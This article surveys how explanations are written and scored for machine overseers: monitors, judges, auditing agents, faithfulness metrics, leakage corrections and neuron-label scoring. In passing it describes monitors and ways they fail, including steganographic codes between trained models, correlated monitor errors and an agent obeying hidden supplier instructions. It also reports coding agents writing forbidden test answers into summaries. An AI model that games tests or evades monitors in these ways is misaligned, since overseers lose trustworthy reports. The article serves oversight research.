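# Explanations written for AI overseers

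## What AI overseers read, and how they differ from human readers

In machine learning, an explanation describes why a model behaved as it did or what its internal state contains. People need explanations because a neural network computes with millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can work out its reasons by looking directly at those numbers. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both write and read explanations in ordinary prose. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one advanced AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them.

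The explainer is the model that writes an explanation. The target model is the one whose behaviour or internal state needs explaining. The two may be the same model, as when a chatbot explains its own answer. A machine reader is a model that uses the explanation for a task, such as making a prediction or raising an alarm.

### The readers and their decisions

Some machine readers score descriptions of a model's parts. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's internal state for each token is a long list of numbers called an activation, and a neuron is one position in that list. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write short labels for what makes a neuron respond, and they released labels for all 307,200 neurons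 in the older model GPT-2. The machine reader gets a label and a new passage, then predicts how strongly the neuron would respond to each token if the label were right. The label's score measures how closely those predictions match the neuron's actual values.

A monitor reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and decides whether the agent may continue. Suppose a coding agent is told to fix a program that fails a test, and it writes in its reasoning that deleting the test would be quicker. A monitor that reads this can stop the deletion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking an action before it does harm as the core use of monitoring. Companies may use several monitors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes that read activations,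 a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

A judge decides which answer, argument or explanation is better, or how good a single one is. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge AI agents' analyses of 13 datasets. GPT-4o compared each analysis with one by human experts and graded it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

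In a debate, two models defend opposing answers before a judge, and each reads the other's argument to rebut it. If one model quotes clause 9 to argue that a contract allows early termination, its opponent must choose between disputing that reading and citing a later clause that overrides clause 9. The choice matters most when the judge will not read the whole contract.

An auditing agent investigates a model as a whole, often before its release. It chooses its own experiments, reads what its tools return, and must determine what, if anything, is wrong with the model and why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read prose descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause more effectively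 than the baseline agents. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports no clear gains for agents equipped with a related tool, activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations.

### The texts they read

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. It isn't an explanation in the usual sense, but a reader can treat it as evidence of how the model got there. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

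A model gives an after-the-fact self-explanation in reply to a question such as "Why did you delete that file?" Unlike a chain of thought, which may have contributed to the action, this text cannot have done so. The explanation can still help an overseer. In the experiments in *Monitoring monitorability*, monitors did better when they also saw a model's reasoning in answer to follow-up questions.

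Feature labels are much shorter, often just a phrase. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, so researchers often label features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, or roughly a weighted mix of the numbers in an activation. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because the network can use only a few directions at a time, each one tends to represent a single recognisable pattern. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would be too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" would be too narrow.

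A verbal description covers a whole activation in a few paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model describe an activation from Claude Opus 4.6, taken at the end of a couplet's first line, where a man sees a carrot and "had to grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme Claude went on to use. They trained the describing model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high numerical reward more likely. The reward is higher when a second model can rebuild the original activation more accurately from the description alone.

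Arguments and formal proofs are about the question itself and need not reflect how any model reached its answer. An argument gives a reader reasons to accept a conclusion. In a formal proof, every step follows fixed rules, so a simple program can check it without a language model.

### How a machine reader differs from a person

Most research on explanations has assumed a human reader. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still asks whether users understand an explanation and reach their goals with it, as well as whether it reflects the model's computation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that models work out what a particular person knows and tailor their explanations in conversation, but describes this as less suitable for models that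 may deceive.

A text that works well for a person can work badly for a model. Singh and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite statistical models to make their predictions accurate and their printed summaries clear enough for GPT-4o to answer questions about the models' behaviour. GPT-4o answered 17% of the test questions correctly from the summary of TabPFN, the most accurate of the standard models. It answered 71% correctly for one of the rewritten models, which predicted almost as well as TabPFN. The new models also raised the grades that AI agents received for analysing 13 datasets by 8% to 73%. However, GPT-4o was both the reader during the rewriting and the judge of the agents' analyses, so part of the gain could reflect GPT-4o's own preferences.

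The most obvious difference between AI overseers and human readers is cost. Singh and colleagues collected nine grades for every combination of dataset, agent and set of tools, which comes to 1,872 readings of a full data analysis. Few projects could pay people for that, and a monitor on a busy system has far more to read. Developers can also give an AI overseer more computing time to think, and *Monitoring monitorability* reports that this helps a weak monitor catch more from a strong agent.

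Researchers can give one fresh copy of a model an explanation, another copy no explanation and a third an edited version, then compare the results. They can't do this with a single person, who can't unread the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and measuring how the reconstructed activation moved. Kim and colleagues expect reproducible comparisons to be very hard when a person's replies are part of the method. Researchers can also swap one machine reader for another, which may change the result. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tried four language models as readers. Explanations helped three of them slightly, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern.

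The explainer and the reader can also learn together. In the Anthropic work, both start as copies of the target model, and each training step adjusts both to improve the reader's reconstruction. That goal doesn't require readable English. The descriptions stay readable because the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the explainer for drifting. People also adapt to one another's writing, but they still share a language with everyone else. Two models trained together might drift towards a private code, which is one way steganography (information in a text beyond its ordinary meaning) can arise.

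The overseer and its target are often closely related models. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. Two copies of a model may overlook the same flaw because they are alike, which is known as correlated error.

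Unrelated models can also share mistakes. Poché and colleagues tested model readers on a set of items, half of which a target classifier had got right and half wrong. Some readers saw only the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still agreed with the classifier on more than 70% of items in several datasets, so even if they matched all of its correct answers, they must have reproduced at least 40% of its errors. Ambiguous items, where the official answer is doubtful, may account for some of this overlap. Even so, the overlap is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

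Finally, anyone with a copy of a machine reader can search it for weaknesses by trying thousands of phrasings and keeping those that work. Ordinary optimisation can also find these weaknesses without an attacker. Singh and colleagues' coding agent typically went through 50 to 200 rounds of revision against GPT-4o's test results. To guard against this problem, the researchers instructed the agent not to write the test answers into the summaries, and withheld 157 of their 200 tests from the revision process. Defenders can search for weaknesses too, and OpenAI lists simulated attacks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system) among the checks on its own monitors.

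### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Earlier work had often conflated the two. The distinction also applies to machine readers if plausibility means how convincing the text is to its reader, whether human or machine.

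Suppose a model that sorts customer emails has learned from its training data to mark a message as urgent whenever the last sentence lacks a full stop. A customer writes about a failed payment due tomorrow and forgets the full stop. "Urgent because a payment deadline is near" is a plausible explanation, but the faithful one is "Urgent because the final full stop is missing", absurd as it sounds. Testing the model on edited versions of the email shows which explanation is faithful, but reading the explanations more carefully does not. The label changes when the full stop is added and stays the same when the deadline is removed.

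Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to an AI judge that sees only the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Both works treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it will depart from it somewhere, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

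### Properties that can come apart

A false text can be plausible to a reader, so plausibility is not a goal in itself for an overseer. The properties below are better candidates. A text can have any of the failures in the right-hand column and still do well on at least one of the other properties.

| Property | What it requires | How a text can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The reader predicts or decides better with the text than without it | A true account adds nothing to what the reader could already guess |
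| Sufficiency | The text contains enough information for the reader's task | An accurate summary leaves out the one figure the reader needs |
| Legibility | This particular reader can follow the text | A complete record uses notation the reader cannot parse |
| Resistance to persuasion | The text does not win the reader over to a wrong answer | A fluent argument talks the reader out of a correct judgement |
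| Checkability | The reader can verify the text with the skill and time it has | A correct proof skips steps the reader cannot fill in |
| Freedom from hidden messages | The text carries nothing beyond its ordinary meaning | An accurate report signals to an accomplice through its word choice |
| Faithfulness | The text reflects what caused the behaviour | The payment deadline, in the email example |

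Faithfulness, legibility and usefulness can vary separately, partly because they depend on different things. Faithfulness depends only on the text and the target model. Legibility depends on the reader, and usefulness also depends on the reader's task and prior knowledge. Singh and colleagues give an example of a text that was sufficient but hard to use, a model summary consisting of the short equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. The machine reader could work out the prediction for a given input, but it failed to find an input that yields a given prediction, although the equation contains everything the calculation needs.

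An explanation can also be useful without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

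Training can widen these gaps because it improves whatever the reward measures. The reward in the Anthropic work measures reconstruction and does not directly measure truth. If a passage is about a historical dynasty, the resulting description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. This is a confabulation, a fluent claim that is false or has no basis in the thing explained. It may even help the machine reader, because the wrong king's name still points to the right dynasty.

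## Usefulness: whether the explanation lets the reader predict the model

An explanation can be useful without being true, so usefulness needs its own test. The most common test measures how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions of the model's behaviour on related inputs. A model is simulatable to the extent that a reader can predict its behaviour. The score for neuron labels works on the same principle, but it uses predictions of a neuron's response instead of a model's answer.

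Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested in two ways whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. In forward simulation, the reader studies some inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicts the outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an edited version of that input.

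Their precautions matter just as much for machine readers. They first measured each person's accuracy without explanations, and they never tested people on the inputs that the explanations described. The model had got half of the test items wrong, so a person who predicted the right answer every time would score 50%. Over more than 2,100 predictions by trained undergraduates, few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which lists the features that pushed an output up or down, raised accuracy by 11 points on income records but had no clear effect on film reviews. The students' ratings of the explanations, which measure plausibility, did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test, so such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring usefulness.

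### The gain and the normalised gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use counterfactual simulation with language models as readers. The reader makes each prediction twice. Both times it sees the original question, the target model's answer and a related question. Only the second time does it also see the explanation. If A₀ is the reader's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then:

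gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the share of questions the reader gets wrong without the explanation, so the normalised gain is the net proportion of those errors that the explanation removes. A value of 1 means the reader now predicts perfectly, 0 means the explanation did not change the reader's accuracy, and a negative value means it made the reader less accurate.

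Suppose a model refuses a loan to a nurse with £9,000 of card debt and explains that the debt is too large for her income. The reader then predicts the model's decisions on 100 applications that differ from hers in one or two details. The reader gets 70 right without the explanation and 79 with it. The gain is 9 points, and the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement achieved, is 9/30, or 30%. A stronger reader might go from 90 to 93, a gain of 3 points but the same normalised gain. The normalised gain becomes unstable when the baseline is very high. For a reader that starts at 95, one more correct prediction raises it by 20 percentage points.

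A reader can also raise its baseline score by solving the task itself and assuming that the target model gave the same answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the reader to predict the other AI's behaviour, not to answer the question. That may not be enough, since scores generally fell when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their readers to simulate the target model. Harder questions seem to work better. In the same experiments, explanations helped most when the reader had to distinguish emotions such as anger and annoyance, a task on which the target classifier itself did poorly.

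### Answer leakage

An explanation such as "I chose C because C is the best option" lets a reader identify the model's answer with perfect accuracy without revealing anything about how the model chose it. This problem, called answer leakage, is serious for any test that asks the reader to predict the answer being explained.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. Their reader, a small language model called T5, predicted each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. If the reader could get the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and took the plain average:

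leakage-adjusted score = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 lower it by 30 points. The overall gain is 6 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is −10. Equal weighting prevents the gain from leaking explanations from hiding the failure of the rest. However, it makes the score noisy when one group is very small, because that group still gets half the weight.

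Correcting for leakage reversed the ranking of model and human explanations on a set of commonsense questions. Before the correction, the reader predicted answers with 92% accuracy from one model's explanations and 90% accuracy from explanations written by people. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for the people. About 85% of the human explanations also leaked the answer, but they contained something else that helped the reader, so leakage alone doesn't make an explanation bad. Crowd workers tended to rate leaking explanations higher, and leakage predicted their ratings better than the reader's overall accuracy did.

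Counterfactual tests avoid the simplest kind of leakage, because the reader already has the original answer in both conditions, but other kinds are still possible. In one earlier test design, researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" so that readers could not rely on their own knowledge of the task. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only named the class behind each label. It outscored every genuine method of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a dummy whenever a test hides the class names.

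### Self-explanations from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models released in 2025, from the very small Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from seven public datasets and explained its answers. Six of the datasets were tables of records that the researchers turned into prose, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups.

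The study used 7,000 pairs of questions. For the tables, the second question in a pair was another real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Earlier studies often inserted random words or asked a language model to invent variations, which can produce medically impossible patients. Five models acted as readers, and the main results are averages over all five.

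Every model's explanations helped readers predict its behaviour. The gain in accuracy ranged from 3.8 percentage points for Qwen 3 0.6B to 10.8 for Gemma 3 4B, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised readers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removed about a third of their errors. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

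Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated that even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. The gain from the explanations was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The normalised gain also varied widely by topic. It was 43% on diabetes questions and 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made readers clearly worse at predicting the model, with a normalised gain of −30%.

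Mayne and colleagues also list, for ten models, how often all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. This happened in about 15% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B and 6% to 9% for the commercial models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It did nothing, and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would do nothing again. These figures probably overstate the harm done by explanations, since they include questions the readers would have got wrong without them.

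Mayne and colleagues then tested whether a model explains its own behaviour better than another model can. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. Self-explanations did better for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The advantage held even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

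The substitutes did almost as well as the self-explanations, which may be the more striking result. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families. Across the five families, substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the gain from self-explanations. Most of the usefulness therefore came from information that another capable model could provide after seeing the same question and giving the same answer. An explanation could score well by giving a sensible general account of how language models judge heart disease, without describing what this particular model did.

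Explanations also made readers less likely to predict changes that didn't happen. When the target model's answer stayed the same on the related question, Qwen3-32B as a reader wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Some of this improvement might come from any text that makes the original answer seem firm. The normalised gain is good evidence that self-explanations are useful, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. Intervening on the target model is a better test of faithfulness.

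### Statistical models that describe themselves to a language model

Singh and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied the prediction test to a different kind of explanation, the printed summary of a statistical model. For each test, they generated artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus random noise, with a third variable that had no effect. They fitted a model to the data and printed its summary. They then gave GPT-4o only the summary and a question, such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other variables are 0. The model passed if GPT-4o's answer was close enough to the correct value.

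Besides simple predictions, the 200 tests covered which variables mattered, how much the output would change if an input changed, and which input would produce a given output. The coding agents that rewrote the models worked with only 43 of the tests, and the other 157 were held out. The agents also received a score for how well each model predicted 65 real datasets. Over nine runs, Claude Code and Codex produced 467 new models.

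Among the standard models, those that predicted more accurately tended to have less readable summaries. TabPFN was at the accurate extreme and ordinary linear regression at the readable one. GPT-4o correctly answered 69% of the held-out questions about linear regression, which predicted real data fairly poorly. It correctly answered only 49% for the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which researchers designed for people to interpret. The best of the new models largely avoided this trade-off. They included HingeEBM, which scored 71%, and another model that scored 80% but made middling predictions.

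Several models, most of them from Codex at its highest effort setting, did very well on the development tests but much worse on the held-out ones. When the researchers read the summaries, they often found answers to the development tests written into the text, which the instructions had forbidden. Optimisation produced this answer leakage. Without the held-out tests, these summaries would have looked like the best in the study.

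The weakest AI agent's data analyses improved the most on the BLADE benchmark. The average grade of GitHub's Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4.4 with standard tools to 7.5 with the new models, while that of Codex, the strongest agent, rose from 8.1 to 8.7. To check whether agents simply did better when told to use a particular package, the researchers pointed them to two established packages instead. The Copilot agents' scores then changed by less than 4%, so the improvement seems to have come from the new models' contents. On a dataset about mortgage lending, for example, a compact list of coefficients drew the agents' attention to a small effect of the applicant's gender.

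### Formats that suit a machine reader

The most successful summaries had strict length limits. The coding agents capped the depth of a decision tree, the number of variables or the number of breakpoints in a curve, so the summary stayed short however much data the model was trained on. Standard models such as the EBM have no such limit, and their summaries can grow too long for the reader to follow.

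Length also seems to matter for prose. Mayne and colleagues gave readers either a Qwen 3 model's explanation or its full chain of thought. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722. The explanation consistently produced the higher normalised gain. This may be because the model was asked to pick out what mattered, or because what mattered is harder to find in the longer text.

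A good format also makes the answer to the likely question easy to find. A small decision tree shows its predicted value at the end of each branch, so a reader looking for an input that produces a given output can find that value and trace the branch back. With a linear equation, the reader has to do the algebra. Across all the models in Singh and colleagues' development tests, GPT-4o named the most important variable 97% of the time but found an input that would produce a given output only 25% of the time.

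Eight of the ten new models the researchers examined closely had a display designed separately from the predictor. One of them, SmartAdditive, prints a single coefficient when a variable's effect is nearly a straight line and a short table when it isn't. This keeps the summary short while showing which effects a straight line would misrepresent.

HingeEBM's printed summary goes further and omits a component of the model that corrects the errors of the linear equation it shows. The equation appears under the heading "Ridge Regression", although HingeEBM is a different kind of model. In the researchers' example, the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it, but the printed equation gives a single slope of 1.54. If x₂ falls from 0 to −2, the equation implies a drop of about 3.1, while the true drop is 0.6. A reader using this summary would do well on most questions but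 badly on those about negative values of x₂. This is dangerous for an overseer because nothing in the text indicates where the summary stops being reliable.

### What an explanation is worth to a decision

An overseer usually needs to predict a model in order to make a decision, such as whether to block an action or release the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the value of an explanation is how much it can improve a given decision. To apply this idea, an evaluator has to specify the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the available actions, and the utility u(a, s) of taking action a in state s.

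The most that any information V could contribute is the difference between two expected utilities. The first belongs to an ideal reader that sees V and always picks the best action in light of it. The second belongs to an ideal reader that knows only the prior probabilities:

R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

R(∅) = max over a of E( u(a, s) )

greatest possible value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

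The value of an explanation to an actual reader is the average utility of that reader's decisions with the explanation, minus the average without it. Comparing this value with the value to an ideal reader shows whether a disappointing result comes from a lack of information in the explanation or from the reader's failure to use it.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated only from a model's input and output does not help an ideal reader that already has both. The explanation adds no information, and the ideal reader has already drawn every conclusion that the input and output support. Real readers benefit from such explanations only because they miss some of those conclusions.

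An explanation can improve a monitor's predictions without improving its decisions. Suppose a monitor approves or blocks orders placed by an AI purchasing agent, and the agent says it picks the cheapest supplier that can deliver within a week. With this explanation, the monitor correctly predicts the agent's choice in 92 of 100 purchases, up from 80, a normalised gain of 60%. In five of the eight purchases it got wrong, the agent followed instructions that a dishonest supplier had hidden on its website. The monitor might still approve all 100 orders, just as it would have without the explanation.

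Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found a similar gap in practice. They trained models to write chains of thought that let a reader predict the model's answer to a related question. In one version, the original question contained a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and the related question omitted the cue. The reader was in effect a monitor deciding whether the cue had changed the model's answer. In the other version, the related question changed the original in a more general way, such as by asking for the least of something instead of the most.

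Each kind of training improved performance on its own task. The monitoring score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. This score combines the share of influenced answers the monitor caught with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. The reader's accuracy on general variations rose by about 2 points. But Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two tasks. Chains of thought that became better for general prediction did not help the monitor detect the influence of a cue.

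Even the gains in monitoring depended on the type of cue. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that recommended an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that warned against one. An overseer that had measured only the first type would have overestimated how well monitoring worked for the second.

The general task also shows why a baseline reader that never sees the chain of thought is necessary. On two of the four datasets, the reader's accuracy rose because training had made the model's answers more consistent, and so easier to predict even without the chain of thought. The reasoning text was no more useful than before.

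To test explanations in an oversight decision, Guo and colleagues trained two versions of a language model, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. Qwen3-14B, standing in for a human auditor, had to identify which version it was auditing from an input and one to five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reader would need, but they raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Five features raised it by 4. A more capable auditor, or one trained to interpret features, might have done better.

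### How far usefulness depends on the reader

In Mayne and colleagues' study, some readers gained much more than others from the same models' explanations. The normalised gains below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Reader | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
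| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The two strongest readers gained the least from the explanations, even after normalisation. They made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Guo and colleagues' result about ideal readers. A stronger reader can work out more from the question and answer alone, so the explanation adds less. An explanation may therefore become much less useful when a developer upgrades the monitor, even though it is no less accurate.

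The readers agreed much more about which models explained themselves well. Their rankings scored 0.75 for agreement, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Gemma 3 27B appeared to benefit more from explanations by other Gemma models, but the two readers from OpenAI showed no such benefit from GPT-5's explanations.

Singh and colleagues found the same mixture of stable rankings and unstable scores. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.83 and 0.85. But some models scored much lower with GPT-5.4. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard model, fell from 53% to 15%, and TabPFN fell to almost zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the summary lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right, so lucky guesses had made summaries look more useful than they were.

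The resulting formats also depended on the reader. When GPT-5.4 was the reader during the rewriting, the coding agent settled on simple linear models and compact trees more often than on the hinge-based designs that had done well with GPT-4o. This suggests that a format tuned to one reader may need to be retuned for another.

People and models differ as readers too. When Hase and colleagues acted as the readers for 600 items, they were better than T5 at predicting people's answers, and T5 was better at predicting a model's answers, with an average difference of about 13 percentage points. A test with machine readers therefore gives only limited evidence about whether an explanation would help the person who has to act on a monitor's warning.

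## Labels for neurons and features, written and scored by language models

The prediction test also works on labels for the neurons and features inside a model. Language models can write the labels and make the predictions, which is the only practical way to cover the millions of features in large sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200 in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Checking those labels would cost about $6,000 with the cheaper of their two main tests. It has been much harder to establish what a good score means.

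### Writing a label and predicting from it

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The target model, GPT-2 XL, read 50,000 passages while the researchers recorded each neuron's activation for every token. GPT-4, as the explainer, saw the 20 passages on which a neuron was most active and wrote a short label. In a separate session, GPT-4, as the simulator, predicted the neuron's activations on new passages from the label alone. The explainer is usually a different model from the target, but researchers have also trained models to explain their own features.

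The label's score is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations a and the predicted activations p, where ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Suppose the simulator predicts a neuron's activations on the sentence "We meet on Friday morning" from each of two candidate labels.

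| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "times of day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| morning | 2 | 0 | 10 |

All three columns average 2. For "days of the week", the formula gives 60/√(48 × 80), or 0.97. For "times of day", the top of the fraction is 0, so the score is 0, even though the neuron does respond weakly to "morning". Because only the pattern of the predictions matters, the first label would still have scored 0.97 if the simulator had predicted 5 for "Friday" instead of 10.

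Most of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. Scores were even lower for larger target models. The explainer and simulator could in principle collude by using labels as a code that only they can interpret, so the researchers also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring labels.

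In 2023, GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's. They also found that labels for features from sparse autoencoders scored much higher than those for neurons.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they reasoned that whether it is active matters more than how strongly.

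In detection, the scorer reads the label and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For the label "days of the week", the scorer should accept "We meet on Friday morning" if "Friday" is marked, and reject "The train was late" if "train" is marked.

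The two tests catch different mistakes. The feature in the earlier example responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If its label is just "the word stop", the scorer in detection will wrongly accept a passage about a bus stop. In fuzzing, the marks in that passage will probably fall on other words, so the scorer will correctly reject it and fuzzing will miss the bad label.

Researchers often report the results as balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passages where the feature is active and passages where it isn't:

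balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

If a test has 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones, a scorer that labels every passage as activating is right 80% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as random guessing.

Fuzzing and detection cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and their scores agree with people's judgments about as well. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

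All three tests depend on which passages the researchers choose. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each label on the five passages with the strongest activations and five random ones. The five strongest would all contain "2000". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will expose the mistake, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

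This was a problem for OpenAI's labels. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, using both text chosen to fit each label and text that activated each neuron. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only half of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

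Purely random passages are no better for testing labels. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random test set would probably contain neither, so it couldn't distinguish a good label from a bad one.

### Scores earned without reading the label

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such shortcuts in fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. A typical test there has 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones.

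The number of marks in a passage was a clue to whether it was activating, because the code that built the tests marked the two kinds of passage differently. In an activating passage, it marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the passage's peak. In non-activating passages, it marked a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activation in the activating passages, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach 30% of the peak, so the non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones had 1.9.

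Chen wrote a rule that rejects a passage only if it has exactly the number of marks used for non-activating passages. In one test, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so the rule classified all 25 passages correctly. Over 1,001 tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

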